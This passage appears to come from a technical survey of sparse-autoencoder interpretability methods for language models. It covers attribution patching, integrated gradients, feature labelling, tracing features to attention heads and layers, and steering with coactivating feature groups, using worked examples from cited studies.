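A more direct approach is to rank features by their effect on the output. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) do this for grammatical agreement in Pythia-70M. One pair of prompts is "The teacher" and "The teachers", and the output measure $m$ is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The score is the indirect effect defined earlier, with the sign reversed so that a positive value means that patching the feature $f$ raises $m$:

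$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid do(f = f_{\text{patch}})) - m(x)$$

Here $x$ is the original prompt and $f_{\text{patch}}$ is the feature's value on the second prompt. When there is no second prompt, Marks and colleagues set $f_{\text{patch}}$ to zero.

Measuring the effect exactly takes a separate run of the model for each feature. Features that have the same value on both prompts can be skipped, but the number of runs still mounts up over many layers, token positions and prompts. Marks and colleagues had 19 dictionaries of about 33,000 features each, even for a model as small as Pythia-70M. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate based on the gradient, which is the rate at which $m$ changes as the feature's activation changes:

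$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial f}\right|_{f_{\text{clean}}} (f_{\text{patch}} - f_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $f_{\text{clean}}$ is the feature's value on the original prompt. One backward pass, the method used to compute gradients during training, gives the gradient of $m$ with respect to the whole activation vector. The inner product of that gradient with a feature's decoder direction is the gradient of $m$ with respect to that feature, so estimating the effects of all the features takes little extra computation.

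Suppose the gradient is 0.4 and the feature's activation goes from 0 on the original prompt to 5 on the other. The estimate is 0.4 × 5 = 2.0, which is right only if the gradient stays at 0.4 over that whole range. If the effect saturates, each further increase in the activation adds less to $m$. For example, if the gradient falls evenly from 0.4 at an activation of 0 to zero at an activation of 5, its average is 0.2 and the true effect is 1.0, half the estimate.

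Saturation can also hide an effect completely. If the two prompts swap roles, the activation goes from 5 to 0, and the gradient at the starting point is zero. Attribution patching then estimates the effect as 0, although the true effect is −1.0. It can therefore leave an important feature off the shortlist because the model's response to that feature was already at its maximum.

Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient at $N$ points between the two values:

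$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = (f_{\text{patch}} - f_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\alpha} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial f}\right|_{\alpha f_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha) f_{\text{patch}}}$$

where $\alpha$ takes the values $0, 1/N, \dots, (N-1)/N$. Marks and colleagues use $N = 10$. In the example where the activation goes from 0 to 5, the ten points are 0.5, 1.0 and so on up to 5. The average gradient there is 0.18, so the estimate is 0.9, close to the true effect of 1.0.

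The extra accuracy requires more computation, because each point needs its own forward and backward pass. One set of passes can cover all the features in a dictionary, but dictionaries at successive stages of the model need separate sets, because changing an earlier feature would also change later ones. One pair of prompts requires roughly the following amounts of computation.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
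|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 2, plus 1 per feature | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 2 for all features | 1 for all features |
| Integrated gradients, N = 10 | 2, plus 10 per stage of the model | 10 per stage of the model |

Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects on 30 prompts. Attribution patching was accurate for most features and SAE errors, but it underestimated effects in the first layer's MLP block and in the early layers of the residual stream, where integrated gradients was considerably more accurate. They tested only one grammatical task on a very small model, so researchers working with a larger model would do well to measure the exact effects of a sample of features by patching them, including some with low estimates.

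Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, also consider gradients an unreliable guide to causal effects. Some methods, including RelP, change the rules of the backward pass to get better estimates. Arora and colleagues instead train a score for each component. At each training step, their method draws a random number k, largely replaces the activations of all but the k highest-scoring components with their values from the other prompt, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. This tests components in combination, so it can account for features that compensate for each other's removal. It needs many more passes than attribution patching, and their tests with SAE features used 5,000 training steps per task. The method has the top score on a public benchmark, 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up, but that result is for connections between attention heads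 and MLP blocks rather than SAE features.

### Features that detect and features that act

Contrastive and causal rankings can disagree because a feature that responds to a concept in the text does not necessarily make the model write about it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which detect patterns in the text, from output features, which make certain tokens more likely. They first multiply a feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix, which turns residual-stream vectors into logits. This technique, the logit lens, gives the 20 tokens the feature would promote most if it acted on the output directly.

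The input score is the share of the tokens on which the feature fires most strongly that are also among these 20. The output score requires an intervention. Arad and colleagues run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and greatly amplify the feature. They then take whichever of the 20 tokens the model now ranks highest, with rank $r$ and probability $p$, and compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

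where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is this value minus the same quantity without the intervention.

Two features of Gemma 2 2B show how input and output scores can differ. One in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it moderately does not make the model write "primary", and amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its top tokens are forms of "hair", and amplifying it by the right amount makes the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

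In random samples from Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and those in the last third high output scores, but few had both. Features in the middle layers often scored low on both. They can still be important, because they may affect the output only through later computation. Measuring a feature's indirect effect on a specific task can detect this influence, which a match with 20 tokens would miss.

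Selecting output features improves steering. On AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered text for the presence of the concept, fluency and adherence to instructions, Arad and colleagues report scores two to three times those published for SAEs. Part of that gain comes from their test setup, which gave higher scores even without selection. Within that setup, dropping features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. The higher averages exclude every concept whose feature fell below the threshold, so they are not evidence that SAEs can steer towards those concepts.

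### Automatic labels and how they mislead

After shortlisting features, the next step is to work out what they represent. The standard method is to run the model over a large collection of text, gather the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and use another language model to describe what they have in common. Many of the labels in public feature databases come from this procedure, which describes only the inputs that activate a feature, not the feature's effect on the model's output.

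In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compare labelling features from the inputs that activate them with two ways of labelling them by their effect on the output. One gives the labelling model the tokens that the logit lens ranks highest and lowest for the feature. The other amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose logits change most. To test how well a label describes the inputs that activate a feature, they have a language model write sentences that should and should not activate it, and check whether activation is higher on the sentences that should. To test how well the label describes the feature's effect on the output, they steer the model separately with the feature and with two random ones, and ask a judge model which of the three sets of text fits the label.

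Labels from activating text usually did better on the input test and worse on the output test. In the output test on residual-stream features of Gemma 2 2B, the judge matched these labels to the right text 49 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for logit-lens labels and 55 per cent for labels from changed tokens. Guessing would give 33 per cent. Combining activating text with evidence of a feature's effect on output generally produced the best labels on both tests.

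Describing a feature accurately can require looking at both the text that activates it and the words it promotes. One feature studied by Gur-Arieh and colleagues fires on text about competition in business and finance, so a label based on that text would describe it as a business feature. When amplified, it promotes words to do with war. Together, these suggest a feature for expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war". In a sample of 100 features, the researchers found that labels based on activating text and labels based on output were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For the rest, the output label either added a different aspect or described a broader concept.

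A feature that never fires on a collection of text can be wrongly labelled "dead" if the text lacks the inputs that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features of Gemma 2 2B with no recorded activations and wrote prompts based on the tokens these features promote. The prompts activated 62 per cent of the supposedly dead features in the residual stream and 9 per cent of those in the MLP blocks.

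Human labellers also make mistakes. Marks and colleagues noticed that their raters tended to describe features by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlook grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. A feature that detects plurals could easily get a political label if its strongest examples came from news reports.

Labels for abstract abilities are especially risky. Ma and colleagues tested features that seemed to represent reasoning, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they took the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d between reasoning and other text. They then inserted a few of the words or phrases that most strongly activated each feature into text without reasoning. This activated 45 to 90 per cent of the features, depending on the combination. Many were apparently responding to words such as "wait" or "but", which are common in written-out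 reasoning.

For the features that did not respond to inserted words, Ma and colleagues had a language model search for counterexamples. The model wrote non-reasoning text that activated these features, and paraphrased genuine reasoning so that it no longer activated them. No feature met all the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. The criteria are demanding, and the share of features that responded to inserted words is probably an overestimate, because the study scored each feature by its strongest response to any of several kinds of insertion. The result leaves open whether a group of features could track reasoning when no single feature does.

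One possible explanation is the sparsity penalty. Suppose reasoning text always produces a cue of strength 3 along one direction, while the reasoning itself is spread over 100 other directions at a strength of 0.3 each. The two parts have the same total length, since 100 × 0.3² = 3². If the dictionary contains all 101 directions, each at right angles to the others, and the penalty $\lambda$ is 1, the best sparse code subtracts 0.5 from every strength and sets any strength below 0.5 to zero. This leaves the cue at 2.5 and removes the reasoning entirely. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this result for an idealised SAE, and present it as a motivation for their tests rather than a full account of how real SAEs behave.

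### Choosing and judging on different examples

A search through thousands of features will always find some that fit a small set of examples by chance. Lee's study of contradiction and paradox in Gemma 3 4B used the same 85 prompts to select features and to show how they behave. One selected feature fired on three of the 32 paradox prompts (9 per cent) and on none of the other prompts. If a feature fires on three of the 85 prompts at random, the chance that all three are paradoxes is about 5 per cent. Among 40 such features, we would expect about two to look like perfectly selective paradox detectors. Lee therefore calls the features candidates and recommends testing them on a much larger, independent set of text.

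The remedy is to set some examples aside for testing before the search begins. Paraphrases of the same sentence should stay on the same side of the split, because otherwise a feature that responds to a particular phrase could pass the test. Lee split the data this way for the linear probes in the same study, keeping each original statement with its variants and its control.

Any settings that the researcher tunes also need testing on new data. Dimakopoulos and colleagues chose their features and steering strengths on one set of questions, then ran each configuration once on 10,481 others. The average relative gain in accuracy fell slightly, from 23.0 to 21.2 per cent. For Gemma alone it fell from 14.5 to 10.4 per cent, so more than a quarter of the improvement did not carry over to new questions.

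## Tracing a feature to the attention heads, MLP blocks and layers that produce it

A shortlisted feature is a unit of the SAE, which is a separate network from the model under study. Researchers can trace the feature to the model's own parts because the feature's input is a sum to which each attention head or MLP block adds one term. The size of that term shows how much the part contributed on a given prompt.

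### Splitting a feature by head and by token

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, worked this out for attention layers. At each token, every head $j$ in a layer produces a vector $z_j$. As in Gemma Scope, the SAE reconstructs these vectors joined end to end, so each coordinate belongs to a known head. The encoder row of feature $i$ splits into matching blocks $w_{i,j}$, and the feature's strength is

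$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_i + \sum_j w_{i,j} \cdot z_j\Big)$$

Kissane and colleagues call the list of terms $w_{i,j} \cdot z_j$ the direct feature attribution. Suppose three heads contribute 2.1, 0.3 and −0.2, and the bias is −0.5. The sum is 1.7, which ReLU leaves unchanged because it is positive. If the first head's output were set to zero, the sum would be −0.4 and the feature would not activate. The feature would still activate without the second head, when the sum would be 1.4, or without the third, when it would be 1.9. The first head is therefore responsible for the feature on this prompt.

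Each head's vector is also a sum. For every token $s$ up to the current one, the head computes a value vector $v_j(s)$, which holds the information it can pass on, and an attention weight $A_j(s)$. The weights add up to 1. The head's contribution therefore splits by token:

$$w_{i,j} \cdot z_j = \sum_s A_j(s)\,\big(w_{i,j} \cdot v_j(s)\big)$$

If the first head gives two tokens attention weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and their value vectors have inner products of 3.0 and 0.75 with the encoder block, the tokens contribute 1.8 and 0.3, which sum to the 2.1 above. This split treats the attention weights as fixed ("frozen"), even though the model computes them from the same text.

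One feature that Kissane and colleagues traced this way, in a two-layer model, predicts the token "board" by induction, which means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier. If "board" followed "black" earlier in the text, the feature fires on the next "black". Across 10 million tokens, a single head accounted for 94 per cent of the variance in the feature's input. When the feature's activation was above 5, earlier "board" tokens accounted for more than 99.9 per cent of it. So the head copies "board" from the place where it last followed "black".

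Some features have more than one source. Another feature in the same model is active inside questions that begin with "Which", and three heads each accounted for more than a tenth of its variance, so examining only one of them would have given an incomplete account. Splitting the variance by token was still informative, because "Which" tokens accounted for over 95 per cent of it when the feature's activation was above 2.

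### Head roles in GPT-2 Small

Direct feature attribution needs prompts. A quicker version uses only the SAE's weights. The decoder direction of feature $i$ also splits into one block per head, $d_{i,k}$, and the length of each block indicates how much of the feature the head usually writes:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

Blocks of length 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 give scores of 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13. In the two-layer model, 586 features scored at least 0.6 for the induction head, and 450 of them passed a test of whether they fired where induction would predict. Of 500 features that scored below 0.1 for that head, three passed.

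In 2024, Kissane and colleagues used these scores to study all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 100 million parameters. They examined the ten highest-scoring features for each head. Heads in the first layers mostly handled single words and word pairs, those in the middle layers handled more abstract matters such as justification or time, and those in the last layer mostly made grammatical adjustments. All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads, so about 90 per cent of the heads appear to do at least two jobs.

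That percentage depends on one person's judgement of what counts as related. One head's top ten features all tracked the topic of the text, but the annotator counted the head as polysemantic because the topics had little in common. The 14 exceptions are uncertain too, since a head could have a second role that appears only in its lower-ranked features. The ranking also favours features that rely on one head, so it misses work that several heads share.

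The scores were more useful for generating hypotheses that the researchers could test without an SAE. The top features for one head in layer 10 suggested that it copies digits and completes web addresses. On artificial examples of each task, ablating this head raised the prediction loss more than ablating any other head in the layer.

Layer 5 has two induction heads, which had seemed redundant. The features suggested that head 5.1 continues a sequence only after at least two matching tokens, while head 5.5 does so after one. On random repeated tokens, head 5.1's average attention to the correct token rose from under 0.3 with one matching token to over 0.7 with longer matches, while head 5.5's was already about 0.7 with one. Kissane and colleagues then changed a token in real passages with longer matches so that only one token still matched. Average attention to the correct token fell from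 0.55 to 0.05 for head 5.1, but was still 0.43 for head 5.5.

Features can also separate signals that come from the same heads. GPT-2 Small can do the name-completion task that Cunningham and colleagues used. If John and Mary go shopping and John then gives something away, the model predicts "Mary" as the recipient. Wang and colleagues had found that induction heads in layers 5 and 6 pass on something about the position of the repeated name, but had not established what. When Kissane and colleagues ablated the features of layer 5 one at a time, three stood out among hundreds. All three fired on repeated words and depended on whether the word's earlier occurrence came before or after "and".

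To test this, they patched in the outputs of both attention layers from prompts that had different names and extra filler text but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93 per cent of the logit difference between the two names, relative to a baseline of setting the outputs to zero. Patching from prompts that changed only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43 per cent. The signal therefore depends largely on the word "and", a dependence that would be hard to discover from the heads' attention weights alone.

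### Following a feature further back

A trace can continue into earlier layers. Once direct feature attribution has identified an important token, a residual-stream SAE can split the stream at that token into features. Each feature's input can then be divided into contributions from every earlier attention and MLP block. If an attention block contributes a lot, its output can be split into attention features, and the procedure can be repeated from one of those features.

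Kissane and colleagues traced a layer-10 feature on the last token of "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". The feature received 0.52 from "is", 0.31 from "friend" and 0.11 from "Dave". One of the residual-stream features at "is" came partly from the layer-2 attention block, whose output at "is" included a feature that fires on the word after "Dave". The model had apparently moved information about the name to "is" and later read it from there.

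The example also shows how incomplete a trace can be. At "is", the SAE error made the largest single contribution, 0.13, while the largest from any feature was 0.07. The residual-stream feature that led back to "Dave" received more from the MLP block in layer 5 than from the attention block in layer 2. The trace cannot continue through an MLP block because the block's nonlinear function does not split into separate terms. Replacing the block with a transcoder can allow the trace to continue.

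### Comparing heads on positive and negative examples

Attribution starts from a feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) instead start from a task and look for attention heads that behave differently when the model can perform it. A positive example is "When Elon and Sam finished their meeting, Elon gave the model to", which the model should complete with "Sam". Replacing the second "Elon" with "Andrej" gives a negative example, which has no correct answer.

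They train a small SAE on the head outputs from just ten examples. It has 200 features, fewer than the vectors it reconstructs have coordinates, so it compresses the head outputs instead of expanding them into a wide dictionary. For each example, they average a head's output over all tokens, encode it, and keep only the number of the strongest feature, which serves as the head's code. If $P$ and $N$ are the sets of codes a head produces on positive and negative examples, its score is

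$$u = \frac{|P \setminus N|}{|P \cup N|}$$

If a head produces codes 3, 7 and 12 on positive examples and codes 3 and 9 on negative ones, two of its four distinct codes occur only on positive examples, so it scores 0.5. A head that always produces code 5 scores 0. Heads that score above a chosen threshold form the proposed circuit. A second version of the method looks for pairs of codes that occur together in two heads only on positive examples.

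O'Neill and Bui tested both versions on three tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out by hand. With one exception, the scores separated the heads in the known circuits from the rest better than three older automatic methods did, and the whole process usually took less than 15 seconds on GPT-2 Small. For the task with names, they kept 40 heads and replaced the outputs of all the others with values from corrupted prompts. The logit difference between the right and wrong names was then 3.62, close to the full model's 3.55. Keeping only the 26 heads found by hand gave 4.11, and keeping 40 random heads from outside the proposed circuit gave −2.23.

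That replacement test is good evidence that the 40 heads are enough for the task. But O'Neill and Bui chose the threshold that best matched the known circuit, which is impossible for a behaviour whose circuit is unknown. They report, though, that the best threshold was about the same for two of the tasks. The score is computed without intervening on the model, so a head could score highly by reacting to the missing repetition without affecting the answer. Codes learned from ten examples also have no established meaning, so the method identifies heads but not the concept they carry.

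### Scoring heads by their alignment with a feature

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, start from a direction $v_c$ that represents a concept, such as the decoder direction of an SAE feature. They run the model on a set $D$ of prompts that contain the concept and score head $h$ in layer $l$ by how closely its output $a_{l,h}$ points in that direction, on average:

$$S_{l,h} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{p \in D} \cos\big(a_{l,h}(p),\, v_c\big)$$

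They applied this to four labelled features of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, for dogs, San Francisco, yelling and the French language. For each feature, they used about 100 prompts on which it reached more than 80 per cent of its maximum activation. In every case, five of the model's 208 heads stood out. The five for French were all in the later layers, which fits earlier findings that multilingual models determine the language of their answer late in the computation.

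Su and colleagues tested the heads by multiplying the heads' outputs by −1. On 3,188 questions in French, the share of answers in French fell from 85.35 to 1.66 per cent. Steering with the SAE feature, at the best strength found in a search, lowered it to 3.98 per cent. But reversing a head's output goes further than ablating it, because it subtracts what the head would normally have added. Part of the effect could therefore come from pushing the model away from French.

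The same change to the San Francisco heads had broader effects. When asked for five cities in California, the model listed New York City, London and Chicago. Su and colleagues suspect that the feature covers more than San Francisco, but the heads may also have other functions, as most heads in GPT-2 Small seem to.

The method also works with concept directions that do not come from an SAE. For mathematical reasoning, the researchers obtained a direction by averaging raw activations over 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Amplifying the five attention heads best aligned with this direction raised the GSM8K score from 84.6 to 85.4 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 54.4 to 56.7 per cent for Gemma 7B. The gains are modest, especially since the 100 questions came from the test set and the researchers searched for the best amplification factor.

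Cosine similarity is an imperfect measure of a head's contribution because it ignores the size of the head's output. A head that writes a vector of length 10 with a cosine of 0.3 adds 3 along the concept direction, while a head that writes a vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 adds only 0.9 but ranks higher. The score also covers heads in every layer, including those after the SAE's layer. These later heads may strengthen the concept, but they cannot have produced the feature. Direct feature attribution is better for identifying the heads that did.

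### Reading a feature's role from the weights

The methods described so far look for the parts of the model that write a feature. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, consider the parts that read it. Their method uses only weights, so they can examine every feature in a dictionary without running the model on any text.

They compare each feature with four sets of the model's weights. Multiplying the encoder direction by the token embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens) shows which tokens tend to activate the feature. The logit lens, which uses the output matrix, shows which tokens the feature promotes. The other two comparisons concern the attention heads in the next layer. To decide where to look, a head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token it can attend to, and gives more weight to tokens whose keys have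 a larger inner product with the query. Multiplying a decoder direction by the head's query and key matrices gives $q_i$ and $k_i$, the feature's effects on the query and the key. The inner product

$$s_{i,j} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the two vectors, estimates how strongly a token with feature $i$ attends to a token with feature $j$.

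Liu and Deng then treat all the features in a dictionary as though they competed for a head's attention. A feature counts as a query specialist if the ten keys it attends to most would receive more than 95 per cent of its attention. It counts as a key hub if the ten queries that attend to it most would give it more than 25 per cent of their attention on average. This competition never takes place in the model, because real tokens contain many features at once, so the classification needs a causal check.

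For that check, they ablated up to 100 features at a time in three models, and paired each with another feature from the same layer that had a decoder vector of similar length and fired at the same position. Ablating a query specialist changed the targeted head's attention more than ablating its partner in 93 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and layer, and ablating a key hub did so in 88 to 98 per cent. In a similar test of features that promote a coherent set of tokens, ablating a feature typically changed the logit of its top token by 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for its partner. All these tests used the prompts that activate each feature most strongly, so they show a feature's effect at full strength but not how often that effect matters.

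The weights also show how features' roles change with depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, early features tend to match input tokens, while the share of features that promote a coherent set of output tokens rises from near zero in the first layers to over half in the last. This agrees with the division between input and output features that Arad and colleagues found in Gemma 2. However, matching a feature to the next layer's queries or keys identifies only the heads that respond to it. Finding the head that produced it still requires one of the earlier methods.

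### A trace through a larger model

Most of these experiments used small models, but *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies the 62-layer Gemma 3 27B. The researchers add a direction for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream at layer 37 and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. With the standard prompt, the model reports an injected thought in a fair share of these runs and never when there is no injection. The researchers then look for the parts of the model that turn the added direction into a "yes".

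Its attribution method multiplies two rates of change. With $s$ as the strength of the injection, $A_f$ as the activation of feature $f$ and $m$ as an output measure such as the difference between the logits for "Yes" and "No", the feature's score is

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial A_f} \cdot \frac{\partial A_f}{\partial s}$$

If a small increase in the injection strength $s$ raises the feature's activation by three times as much, and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to $m$, the score is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. A feature that reacts strongly to the injection but has no effect on the answer scores 0. As with integrated gradients, the researchers average the score over a range of strengths. They then add up the scores of all the features in each layer, together with the SAE error.

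The MLP block in layer 45 had a high total across concepts, and the one in layer 38 did so for several. Layers 39 and 61 stood out among the attention blocks. Experiments on whole blocks confirmed the result for layer 45. Replacing that MLP block's output with its average from runs without an injection reduced detection from 39.0 to 24.2 per cent, the largest drop for any block. It was also the only block whose output significantly raised detection when patched into a run without an injection. The two methods disagreed about attention, since ablating any whole attention block had very little effect. Other blocks may compensate for an ablated one, or the gradients may have overstated the influence of attention.

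The study used transcoders from Gemma Scope 2 to find 200 features in the MLP blocks that push the model towards "No". Many of them become weaker when the researchers inject a concept. Resetting these "gate" features to the values they have without an injection cut detection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Ablating the 200 features with the strongest direct push towards "Yes" made no meaningful difference, although they had looked equally promising in the attribution.

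The trace becomes much less specific before the gates. Hundreds of thousands of features suppress the gates, and the researchers had to reset 441,000 of them to reduce detection from 38.6 to 13.8 per cent. The decision to answer "no" is therefore fairly localised in the later MLP blocks, while the evidence that overrides it is spread over a large part of the dictionaries.

### Where tracing breaks

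The main weakness of direct feature attribution is that it treats attention weights as fixed. In the earlier example, the first head put weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on two tokens and contributed 2.1. If editing a third token changed those weights to 0.1 and 0.9, the head would contribute 0.975, and the feature's strength would fall from 1.7 to about 0.58. The third token therefore affects the feature's strength, but the original attribution assigns it nothing because the head copied nothing from it.

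Researchers can partly fix this by tracing the attention weights as well. Kissane and colleagues did so for one path in the task with names by splitting the query and the key into SAE features. Eight pairs of features accounted for 62 per cent of the variance in the attention scores along that path, while terms involving the SAE error accounted for about 15 per cent. The approach requires good SAEs for both the query and the key. Theirs preserved the model's performance on this task in layers 1 to 6 but had noticeable errors in layer 0 and from layer 7 on, so the researchers could not trace the full circuit.

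Normalisation causes a similar problem. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before a block reads it, so each component affects how much the others contribute to the block's input. If a simplified model divides the stream by its length, and one head writes (3,0) while another writes (0,4), the length is 5 and a block that reads the first coordinate receives 3/5 = 0.6. Attribution with a frozen scale credits all of this to the first head. But without the second head, the length would be 3 and the block would receive 1, so the second head lowered the value by 0.4.

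Liu and Deng's method uses no prompts, so they cannot take the scale from a real one and instead normalise each feature separately. Across 128 heads of Gemma 2 9B, this ranked features almost the same way as no normalisation, with average rank correlations of at least 0.88 in every layer tested. The choice between these two approximations therefore has little effect on the ranking, but the comparison does not measure how closely either matches the model's real behaviour.

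Features that persist through many layers are easy to count more than once. Suppose a block writes a concept into the residual stream at layer 10, and the dictionaries for layers 10, 11 and 12 each contain a copy of the feature. If the concept adds 2 to the output measure, each copy will appear to have an effect of 2, and adding them up gives 6. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* avoids this by adding up effects only over a "complete cut", a set of variables that all the influence has to pass through, with none of them downstream of another. The residual-stream features of a single layer form such a set if the SAE errors are included. The MLP features of different layers do not, because an effect that passes through the block in layer 38 may also pass through the one in layer 45, so the totals for the MLP blocks cannot be read as shares of the total effect.

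Persistence also makes it harder to find where a feature came from. Tracing a layer-30 feature back one layer at a time may only turn up copies of it, so it is better to split its input over all the earlier blocks at once. Some of these contributions may cancel. If one block adds 5 and a later one removes 4, the feature's input is 1, and listing only the positive contributions would misrepresent both blocks. A useful check is to ablate the suspected head or block, rerun the model so that it recomputes the attention weights and normalisation, and see whether the feature weakens as predicted.

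## Grouping features that fire together

A single feature often captures only part of a concept. Feature splitting divides a concept among several features in one dictionary, and a concept that persists in the residual stream has near-copies in the dictionaries of many layers. Researchers can use coactivation to collect these features, putting those that fire on the same tokens into one feature group, then ablating or amplifying the whole group. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) built such groups from a few short prompts and used them to change a model's answers.

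### From a prompt to a feature group

Deng and colleagues run most of their experiments on Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, using the Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs with 16,384 features each. One prompt states the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, then ends with "The capital city of China is". At each token, they keep the five most active features in each layer. The prompt has about 32 tokens, so this leaves at most about 160 features per layer.

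They then compare every remaining feature in one layer with every remaining feature in the next. If $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the activations of two features at token $t$, their correlation across the prompt is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(b_t - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_t (b_t - \bar{b})^2}}$$

The method links the two features if $\rho$ is above 0.9. It then removes every feature that fires on more than 1 per cent of tokens in a large collection of text, because such features turn up in unrelated contexts. The remaining features fall into separate connected components, in which a chain of links joins any two features. Each component is a feature group.

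The steps so far don't use the model's output, so the last step is to ablate each group and measure how much the next-token probabilities change. The change is measured with KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. On most prompts, only two or three groups had a large effect. Deng and colleagues describe the intervention as replacing the activation at each layer with the SAE's reconstruction, which also removes the SAE error. This could inflate the measured effects, so the ranking of the groups is more trustworthy than the size of any one effect.

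### Changing the answer about China

Before any ablation, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97 per cent. Ablating the group that Deng and colleagues took to be for China made "Madrid" the most likely answer, at 39 per cent, followed by "Warsaw" and "Rome", which are still capitals but not China's. Ablating the group they took to be for capital cities made "the" the most likely token, at 12 per cent, with "China" at 7 per cent and "Beijing" at 6 per cent.

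To test whether the groups work in another context, the researchers asked the model directly for China's capital, without worked examples. They replaced one group with another by ablating a group that matched the question and amplifying one that did not, raising each feature in the second group by a fixed fraction of its highest recorded activation. Replacing the China group with the Nigeria group gave "Abuja" a probability of 87 per cent. Replacing the capital-city group with the language group made "Mandarin" and "Chinese" the most likely answers, at 35 and 28 per cent. Replacing both groups produced "English", which they treated as Nigeria's main language, at 75 per cent.

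Some changes were less precise. When the researchers steered a question about China's language towards Nigeria's capital, the most likely first token was "Lagos", at 73 per cent, against 23 per cent for the correct answer, "Abuja". The full answer named both cities. It counts as a success because the scoring method accepts any output of up to five tokens that contains a correct answer.

### Results on three tasks

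The country task covers the capital, currency and language of ten countries. The translation task covers 11 English words in Spanish, French and German. In the verb task, the model has to give a synonym, an antonym, the past tense, the capitalised form or the first letter of one of eight verbs. Deng and colleagues call the country, word or verb the "concept" and the question about it the "relation". The table shows how often steering produced the intended answer.

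| Groups replaced | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

Success on verbs varied widely by relation. Changing the relation succeeded 81 per cent of the time when the target was the first letter, but never when it was a synonym, an antonym or the past tense. Deng and colleagues suggest that a synonym depends too much on context for a fixed set of features to promote it, and that attention heads may handle such relations instead. Some groups may also represent something other than the intended concept. When steered towards the past tense of "sink", the model wrote "sought" and "slid", so that group may represent words that begin with "s".

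In translation, steering away from "fish" often produced words for the sea, a river or a boat. The model apparently still had related information that the "fish" group did not include.

The success rates are probably somewhat inflated. The researchers chose the steering strengths that worked best on these same tests, and the range of strengths that works can be narrow. For countries, success fell from 96 per cent at a strength of 0.10 to 54 per cent at 0.20 and 22 per cent at 0.25. The researchers also extended the lists of accepted answers after inspecting intermediate results. And 12 of the 270 country replacements don't change the correct answer, because France, Germany and Spain share the euro, and the study lists English as the main language of Nigeria, Britain and the United States. These problems could not explain most of the effect on country facts, which also appeared in Gemma 2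 9B, with success rates of 93 per cent for changing the concept, 97 per cent for the relation and 92 per cent for both.

Ablating the country groups left accuracy at 100 per cent on other country questions and on verbs, but lowered it to 93 per cent on translation. Ablating the translation groups lowered accuracy on other translations to 83 per cent without affecting the other tasks. Ablating the verb groups lowered accuracy to between 63 and 73 per cent on all three tasks, so these groups are poorly localised. A full specificity test would need a wider range of text than these three tasks.

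Concept groups tend to start early in the model. Eight of the ten country groups begin in the first layer, as do all the groups for words and verbs. Groups for country facts and translation languages mostly occupy the last quarter to half of the layers. The early start is unsurprising because the word "China" is in the prompt, so its token vector enters the residual stream before the first layer. The word "capital" is also in the prompt, but the capital-city group appears late, which suggests that it pushes the output towards names of capitals rather than detecting the word.

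### Why short prompts make links cheap

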